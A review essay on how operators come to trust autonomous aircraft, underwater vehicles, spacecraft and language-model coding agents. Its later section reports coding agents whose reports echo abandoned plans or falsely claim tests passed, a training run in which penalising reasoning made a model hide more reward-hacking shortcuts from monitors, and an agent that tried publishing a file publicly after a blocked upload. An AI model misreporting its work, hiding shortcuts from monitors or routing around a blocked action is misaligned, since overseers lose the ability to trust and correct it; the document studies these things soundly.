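Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, tracked trust across the phases of a flight. The aircraft was a small two-seater that could taxi, take off, cruise and land using software from the Canadian company Ribbit. A safety pilot on board or a remote pilot on the ground could switch off the software and take control. The tests ran from 2021 to 2023 and produced about 200 hours of data.

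The company had run these flights to develop and demonstrate the software, so nobody recorded trust at the time. Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed cockpit videos, flight displays and graphs from flights they had worked on. They estimated how much they had trusted the software at each moment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much trust the situation had required. Wang and colleagues then compared the two estimates using the threshold model, in which an operator steps in when trust falls below the required level.

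| Phase | Trust required | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Very low | The pilot sometimes preferred to drive |
| Take-off | Rose during the take-off run | The pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch |
| Cruise | Settled at a new level | Trust grew slowly as the flight went well |
| Landing | Highest | The pilot's hand hovered over the switch again |

Pilots often took over on the ground because they were impatient. The software was designed to accelerate and brake more gently than human pilots do. This satisfied the engineers, but a pilot who wanted to get on with testing another part of the flight found it too slow. In the trust curve for one taxi run, this impatience appears as a rise in the threshold. A simpler explanation would be that the pilot had an unstated preference for speed and acted on it. Counting every takeover as a sign of distrust would misclassify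 this one.

Crews also reacted to safe movements. Just after take-off, any sudden drop of the nose raised the pilot's stress and reduced trust, even if the aircraft was stable. In some tests, the aircraft rocked back and forth at increasing speed so that engineers could measure how it handled. Pilots accepted stronger motions when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew that the software had finer control. This apparent undertrust may not have been purely emotional, since a pilot who causes a movement can also anticipate and stop it.

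In cruise, the software always flew more smoothly and precisely than the test pilot, and trust rose gradually. Familiarity with ordinary autopilots probably helped the crew trust it from the start, but may also have raised their expectations.

The trust curves can't test the threshold model because the pilots and engineers estimated their past trust from evidence such as when somebody had switched the software off and how tense the pilot looked. It is unsurprising, then, that their estimates fell below the threshold when somebody intervened. They also knew how each flight had ended, which could have biased their memories.

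Five of the seven authors work for Ribbit, which has an interest in showing that people come to trust its product, and they withheld some details to protect its technology. The paper gives example curves instead of averages over the 200 hours. It also covers normal flight, in which the software kept its given goal. The closest thing to a change of goal would have been a go-around, where an aircraft gives up a landing and climbs away. Wang and colleagues mention go-arounds but don't report how trust changed during one.

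A pilot's hand position is useful evidence because it can reveal caution that a record of interventions misses. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that safety pilots aboard the X-62A, an experimental jet, never had to switch off the AI during its practice dogfights. This is an encouraging sign of the AI's performance, but a pilot who never touched the switch might have kept a hand near it for the whole fight, ready to press it.

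Sensors could help fill this gap. DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency, describes flights in two-seat L-29 jets with cockpit sensors to measure pilots' physiological responses. Researchers wanted to learn how far pilots trusted an AI agent to handle a dogfight while the pilots managed the wider battle. Unlike the estimates from the Ribbit flights, these measurements are taken in the moment, but they reflect stress and workload as well as trust.

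### Underwater vehicles that could adapt but seldom did

Operators of underwater vehicles usually have no disengage switch within reach, so they mostly decide before launch whether to rely on the vehicle. Many vehicles have been able to change their plans for years, but their operators have mostly chosen not to let them.

Adaptive mission planning lets a vehicle's onboard software redefine its mission while it is under way. In January 2008, the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute in California tried it on its Dorado vehicle, using software descended from a NASA planner. The vehicle had to collect plankton from thin layers of water whose depth and extent change with ocean conditions, so a fixed route could easily miss them. The software used sensor readings to estimate the probability that the vehicle was in a layer, and changed the vehicle's course and depth to raise it. It opened a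 sampler when the estimate reached 45 per cent.

The trial succeeded, but an operator could easily have judged the software unfairly. If its estimates were accurate, more than half of the samples it took right at the 45 per cent mark would come from outside the layer, so one such miss would not be a fault. To know whether the software deserved trust, the team would need to compare its estimates with the results of many samples. The software could choose where and when to sample, but it could not give up sampling for some other goal.

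Another team fitted a vehicle with a fish-finding sonar and software that let it follow squid in the Atlantic. The adaptive planning worked but was fully operational on only one dive in 50 missions. A scientist from the project blamed funding agencies, saying they wanted the vehicle to collect as much data as possible and didn't necessarily want to pay for autonomy.

A team in Australia developed adaptive planning for a seabed-mapping vehicle called Sirius but only tested it offline. A scientist on the project said its sponsors were happy with a regular grid of survey lines. Adaptive planning might have shortened the dives, but the team spent so much of each expedition preparing, travelling, and launching and recovering the vehicle that shorter dives would have saved little time. Ship time was also scarce, and using it to test software that would send the vehicle along an unknown path seemed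 too risky.

These teams didn't rely on their adaptive planners, but this is only weak evidence of distrust, because a team can believe that a planner works and still have no use for it. The case for using an adaptive planner is stronger when a vehicle stays out for months or belongs to a large fleet, because people then can't plan every dive themselves.

### What 25 experts blamed

In October 2012, researchers began an online survey on why adaptive planning was not widely used in underwater vehicles for ocean science. The 25 experts who responded averaged nine and a half years' experience. Each divided 100 per cent of their confidence among five explanations: people didn't understand the technology, they were uncertain how the vehicle would behave, it cost too much, its benefits were too small, or its legal position was unclear.

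Fourteen experts named uncertainty about the vehicle's behaviour as the most likely barrier, and it received an average of 37 per cent of the confidence. One wrote that "by far the biggest issue is trust". Another asked why anyone would risk losing a map that a conventional mission could deliver.

The experts then divided some of the explanations into more specific causes. Confidence in a specific cause is the confidence in its parent explanation multiplied by the share of that explanation the expert assigned to the cause. The experts assigned 37 per cent to uncertainty about behaviour, made up of 24 per cent for too few demonstration trials and the rest for poor assessment of risk. The table shows the three leading causes for all 25 experts and for people in four kinds of job.

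| Cause | All | Managers | Engineers | Technologists | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few demonstration trials | 24% | 24% | 42% | 21% | 20% |
| Benefits too small | 18% | 16% | 16% | 27% | 5% |
| Technology too complex | 12% | 7% | 12% | 11% | 29% |

Researchers gave the least weight to small benefits and the most to complexity. They may have understood the technology's potential better than the other groups did, or they may have overestimated demand for it. Each group had only four or five people, so one unusual answer could change its average a lot.

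The survey's structure may also have favoured the conclusion that more trials would help. Experts had to treat the causes as separate, although a team that expects small benefits will naturally pay for few trials. Those who blamed uncertainty about the vehicles' behaviour could attribute it to too few trials or to poor risk assessment, but not to the vehicles being hard to predict. One manager commented that the uncertainty was sometimes a real inability to predict or change what the vehicle would do. Where that was true, the operators' reluctance was well calibrated, and more trials would have confirmed it.

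The survey only shows what experts thought in the early 2010s. More recent practice at Woods Hole suggests some of their caution has lasted. On Sentry's test dive in March 2025, the team let the new planner choose how Sentry returned but not where it surveyed. Practice at one institution doesn't show how common adaptive planning has become elsewhere.

### How many trials would be enough

Calling for more demonstrations leaves open how many an operator should want. Brito, Bose and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of adaptive mission planning and control*, proposed probability as the right measure of the risk from adaptive systems. A simple calculation shows what this demands. If a vehicle fails on a fraction f of trials, the chance that it completes n independent trials without failing is (1 − f)ⁿ. Suppose an operator wants to rule out a failure rate of f or higher with 95 per cent confidence.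 They then need enough faultless trials that

(1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

A vehicle must complete 59 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and 299 to rule out a rate of 1 per cent. The goal reasoning program tested in Chesapeake Bay made the right decision in all six of its runs in the water, but at the same confidence level, that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 39 per cent.

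Observing enough changes of goal takes many more dives, because most dives don't require one. If a vehicle needs to change its goal on one dive in 20, its operators would need about 6,000 dives to see 299 changes, which is more than eight times as many dives as Sentry made with its old controller. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the missions that follow, which is doubtful for changes of goal.

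Operators can't collect that much evidence at sea, but they can stage the events that should change the goal, as the Chesapeake team did with its simulated vessel, or run most of the trials on a computer. Either way, they need some reason to believe the results will carry over to a real mission.

### Testing a spacecraft's decisions step by step

Space agencies and companies have a more severe form of the same problem, because test flights are rare and nobody can recover a satellite that goes wrong. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) describe a "trust gap" in which operators don't trust autonomous systems that have had too little testing, and this distrust limits the chances to test them. They propose a series of tests, each more realistic and more expensive than the last.

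1. Run the software thousands of times in a simple simulation, including unusual cases, and then in a more detailed one.
2. Move it to the processor that will fly, with the simulation still supplying the rest of the spacecraft.
3. Connect real parts, such as the board that controls which way the spacecraft points.
4. If the software depends on cameras or other sensors, test it on robots that imitate the spacecraft's motion.
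5. Test it in orbit.

At each stage of testing, the software's decisions must affect what happens next. Older tests often feed recorded data to the software and check that it runs correctly, which would miss a controller that makes a series of reasonable choices and ends up pointing the wrong way.

Hobbs and colleagues describe how a neural network went through these stages before it steered a small satellite. The network had to keep a sensor pointing in a chosen direction while keeping the Sun at least 45 degrees from its line of sight. After thousands of simple simulations, the team ran ten tests on the flight processor and eight with real control hardware. They skipped the robot stage because the network did not use cameras. The processor tests showed that the network sent commands too often for the satellite to settle between them, and revealed an error in how the software calculated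 those commands.

In orbit, the network kept the sensor on target until the Sun came too close, then turned it away. An operator who saw only the pointing error would have thought the satellite was drifting. Seeing the Sun's position as well would have made it clear that the deviation was sound. The simulations closely matched the flight, but the team made this comparison afterwards, using the satellite's actual starting position. Before a flight, simulations can give an expected range of behaviour, which is enough for an operator to recognise something clearly outside it.

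The team also tested a "watchdog", a statistical model that monitors activity inside the network and predicts how well it will perform. When they applied it to data from the flight, it began to predict worse performance about 900 seconds into the test. The satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds, so an operator would have had nearly six minutes' warning. The warning would have been accurate, but the satellite missed the requirement because it was correctly avoiding the Sun. An operator who took the alert as a sign of failure might have overridden a good decision.

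A watchdog only raises an alarm, so the framework adds guardrails that can intervene. Some change an unsafe command as little as possible, while others hand control to a simpler backup. During tests, a guardrail can let the software keep operating near its limits instead of ending the trial, which yields more evidence from each rare flight. The case study doesn't show how well the guardrails performed, because Hobbs and colleagues left those results to later work.

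These stages make the tests more realistic, but teams also have to decide how much authority to give the software once it works. Mars rover teams let software called AEGIS make a narrow decision, which is choosing targets for the rover's instruments from images the rover has taken. In the day-to-day operations described earlier, people still decide nearly every activity before sending the rover its plan.

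The satellite's network could not adopt new goals. It moved between following its target and avoiding the Sun, but its designers had chosen both aims and trained it to balance them. The network also stopped learning before launch. Hobbs and colleagues expect that some spacecraft may eventually learn in orbit, which would leave less time to test new behaviour before the spacecraft used it. Operators would then have to depend heavily on watchdogs and guardrails, and earlier test results would apply to an older version of the software.

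## Language-model agents that report on their own plan changes

In the experiments described so far, a designer chose what the display showed the operator, or a researcher wrote the explanation that the robot spoke. A language-model agent is a program in which a model such as Claude or GPT chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. The same model drafts the plan, revises it, does the work and writes the summary that the operator reads.

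The transparency levels described earlier set out what a display should contain, but nobody specifies the contents of such a summary in advance. A gauge can be wrong too, but an engineer can test it against known inputs and expect it to behave the same way tomorrow, whereas a model writes a new account each time. If the model planned the seabed survey and skipped six lines, it would also determine whether the summary mentioned them.

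Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which edit files and run tests for a software developer. Here the developer is the operator.

### What coding agents planned, did and reported

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The sessions come from a public collection called SWE-chat and contain 355,942 tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or running a command. The agent in 83 per cent of the sessions was Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic.

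Each session can leave three records: a plan, in which the agent writes what it will do; a log of its tool calls; and a report, which is its final message to the developer. The model writes the plan and the report, but the surrounding software records the log.

To compare the records, the researchers reduced each one to a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. A language model picked out the intended steps from prose plans and the claims from reports. They then measured how far the log L diverged from the plan P:

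divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|.

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both records in the same order, and |P| is the number of planned steps. A second measure, called repair, is positive when the report R resembles the plan more than it resembles the log:

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but instead reads the file, edits it twice and stops. Only two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is one third. If the agent's report mentions an edit and a test run, both match the plan but only the edit matches the log, so repair is 1 − ½, or 0.5.

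In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, average divergence was 0.36, and agents abandoned an average of 27.7 per cent of their planned steps. A step counts as abandoned only if the agent never took an action of that type, so a planned edit to one file counts as done if the agent edited a different one. This rule makes the abandonment figure too low, but errors in extracting the planned steps could make it too high. When the researchers checked 171 extracted steps by hand, 33 were not in the agent's text.

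Developers were no more likely to later change or remove an agent's code when the agent had departed further from its plan. By this rough measure, larger departures were not a sign of bad work, but developers could only correct problems they noticed.

### What the reports left out

On average, a report referred to only 9.4 per cent of the agent's actions, mostly because the reports were short. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, each of which could match only one action, so such a report could cover at most 7 per cent. The researchers also asked a model to reconstruct the log from the report alone. Its reconstructions scored 0.20 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfectly accurate list of four actions would score only 0.13 against a log of 59.

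When agents followed their plans exactly, their reports tended to resemble the log more than the plan. As agents diverged further from their plans, their reports tended to become more like the plan relative to the log (the rank correlation was 0.55). In the sessions with the most divergence, the reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the log. Developers who relied on the reports would therefore be least well informed about what the agent did in the sessions where the plan had changed most.

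This doesn't show that the agents meant to deceive anyone. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that training may favour coherent stories, or that the model may use its plan as an outline for the summary. Stock phrases could also contribute, because a report that always mentions edits and tests will look closer to the plan than to what the agent did whenever it planned to run tests but didn't.

Explicit statements that the agent had dropped a step were probably uncommon, though the study did not count how often reports mentioned an abandoned plan. The 5,450 reports contained 1,075 claims that the agent had not done something, so at most a fifth of the reports included such a claim. Some of those claims would have concerned things the agent never planned to do. A report could also reveal a change of plan less directly, for example by mentioning that the agent used a different library.

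Some reports were wrong. One stated that all tests had passed when the agent had only searched through the test files. Another announced a pull request (a proposal to merge new code), but the log showed no attempt to create one. The researchers tried to measure how often this happened, but the model they used as a judge was too lenient. It accepted 66 of 99 sampled claims, while a person who checked the same claims accepted 36. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the model's verdicts.

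What counts as the plan is also debatable. Agents often wrote a task list early on, then described their next steps after reading the code, and the two agreed poorly. The study combined them, so an agent that sensibly replanned halfway through could seem to diverge from its plan even if it followed the new one. The model that extracted the plans also belongs to the same family as most of the agents.

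Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend showing developers the agent's plan and log beside its report, and marking any claimed outcome that no logged action verified. A survey ship's crew could similarly check a claim of full coverage against the sonar record after recovering their vehicle.

### Feedback that improves in appearance only

Developers also monitor agents by reading the reasoning that many models write before they act. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to this reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

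Words related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the earlier fall in mentions.

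Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. But when the model didn't mention a shortcut in its reasoning, that had become weaker evidence that it hadn't taken one. An operator who rewards an agent for reassuring reports might cause a similar problem, though the Google run did not test this.

### Calibration or habituation

Developers can approve each action an agent proposes, or let it work and interrupt when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how people's habits change as they use Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for people with 750. Experienced users also interrupted more often. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and new users interrupted 5 per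 cent of turns, while experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent.

Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, puts more weight on how little interruptions increased. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users learning to change the settings. Users who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

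Anthropic also looked at why people interrupt, using a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32 per cent, developers supplied missing technical context or corrections, which suggests that many interruptions fill gaps in the original instructions. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Developers changed their requirements in only 5 per cent. This supports the assumption behind Floyd and colleagues' robot controller that operators rarely interrupt because their own goals have changed.

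The evidence of habituation is stronger when people approve individual commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approved 97 per cent of permission requests. That approval rate could be well calibrated, since most commands are safe. To test people's attention, a research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

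Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and 5 per cent among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. People who click through requests quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 of them. Even so, the decline is consistent with "approval fatigue", which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve.

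The company used these results to argue for its own product, auto mode, in which the automated check replaces most requests. But in the same company's data, developers rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A rejection may only be a request for changes, but it suggests that people still examine plans when they no longer examine each command. Operators may therefore judge better if a system consults them about a few important choices. Similarly, in the MIT experiments, frequent prompts to review a schedule made a team less effective.

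However, when an agent changes its plan midway, the developer may never be shown the new plan. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another route by itself. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the check stopped it. Like the survey vehicle's short cut through the marine reserve, the new step would have served the goal but broken a limit that may never have been stated.

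The best sign that people's trust is calibrated is that those with more expertise delegate more and get better results, as they would if they understood what the agent could do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. A typical instruction from an expert in the subject led to 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Between 28 and 33 per cent of sessions by people of at least intermediate expertise ended in verified success, compared with 15 per cent for novices. But a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and experts may simply give clearer instructions.

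The data don't show whether experienced developers interrupt at the right moments, because they don't separate turns that were going well from those that were going wrong. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since 14 August 2026, so a high rate of automatic approval is now even weaker evidence of trust.

### Language models that plan for robots and drones

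The trace study, the usage data and the test with dangerous commands all concern software, which is unusually easy to supervise. As Anthropic points out, people can test code, compare versions and review it before release. Only 0.3 per cent of the actions in the trace study matched a pattern for irreversible commands. A vehicle, however, can't recover the battery power it spends on the wrong survey lines, and its operator may be out of contact. Reports that drift towards an abandoned plan could be a problem for vehicles too, but the trace study provides no evidence about vehicles.

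A few studies have examined language-model planners outside coding. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared people's trust in a language model and in a conventional planner on problems written in a standard planning language. Trust depended mainly on whether the plans were correct. The model's explanations helped people judge the plans more accurately but had little effect on trust. Letting the model refine its plan may have raised trust, but it did not significantly improve people's judgement.

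In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), people worked with a language model on plans for software agents. They often checked intermediate results early on, but checked less in the second half of the task as they hurried to finish. They were more careful when they expected a change to be risky. Their average trust was 3.6 out of 7 beforehand and 5.5 during the task, though the first rating was of language models in general.

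With real robots, the main difficulty so far has been getting the plan the person wanted. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025), people asked a language model to adapt a robot's plans for handling objects such as a jug and a sponge. Of 24 requests, three gave unsatisfactory results and four gave only partly satisfactory ones. In some of those four, the model left out a requested change, and in others it added one nobody had asked for.

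Asking for approval before acting gives the operator a chance to catch such additions. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) describes a pilot in which people told robots what to do with electric-car batteries and approved an ordered list of steps before anything moved. They reported a low workload and took about 200 seconds per request, compared with roughly 300 for manual planning. But the pilot was small, and a second language model and a filter had already removed formatting and consistency errors from the lists, so it provides little evidence about whether people would have caught a bad plan.

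Operators can also report to the agent. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), a remote operator took control when a robot failed, for example to pick up a bottle it had dropped, and the language model replanned from the operator's report of the outcome. The robots made more progress with this help than without it, though one operator error made two robots collide. Reports used for replanning need to be as accurate as those given to operators.

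Evidence about drones is thinner. People in a simulated disaster exercise reported high trust and less workload with AI support (*A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*, 2026), but their ratings don't show that the trust was warranted. Iannoli (2026), in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, tested six language models on four simulated missions in which a user states an objective and the software runs the whole swarm.

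*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) offers operators a predictable finishing time as a partial substitute for a predictable route. The operator writes one sentence, such as a request to check some houses because one may be on fire, and the system plans the drones' mission. From simulated flights with one to five drones, the researchers derived a simple rule for how long a mission will take, so the operator can decide how many to send. The operator would know when to expect an answer, but not where each drone would fly or how close it might come to the houses. The researchers tested the system in 255 simulated missions without human participants, so they do not yet know whether a predictable finishing time would be enough for operators.
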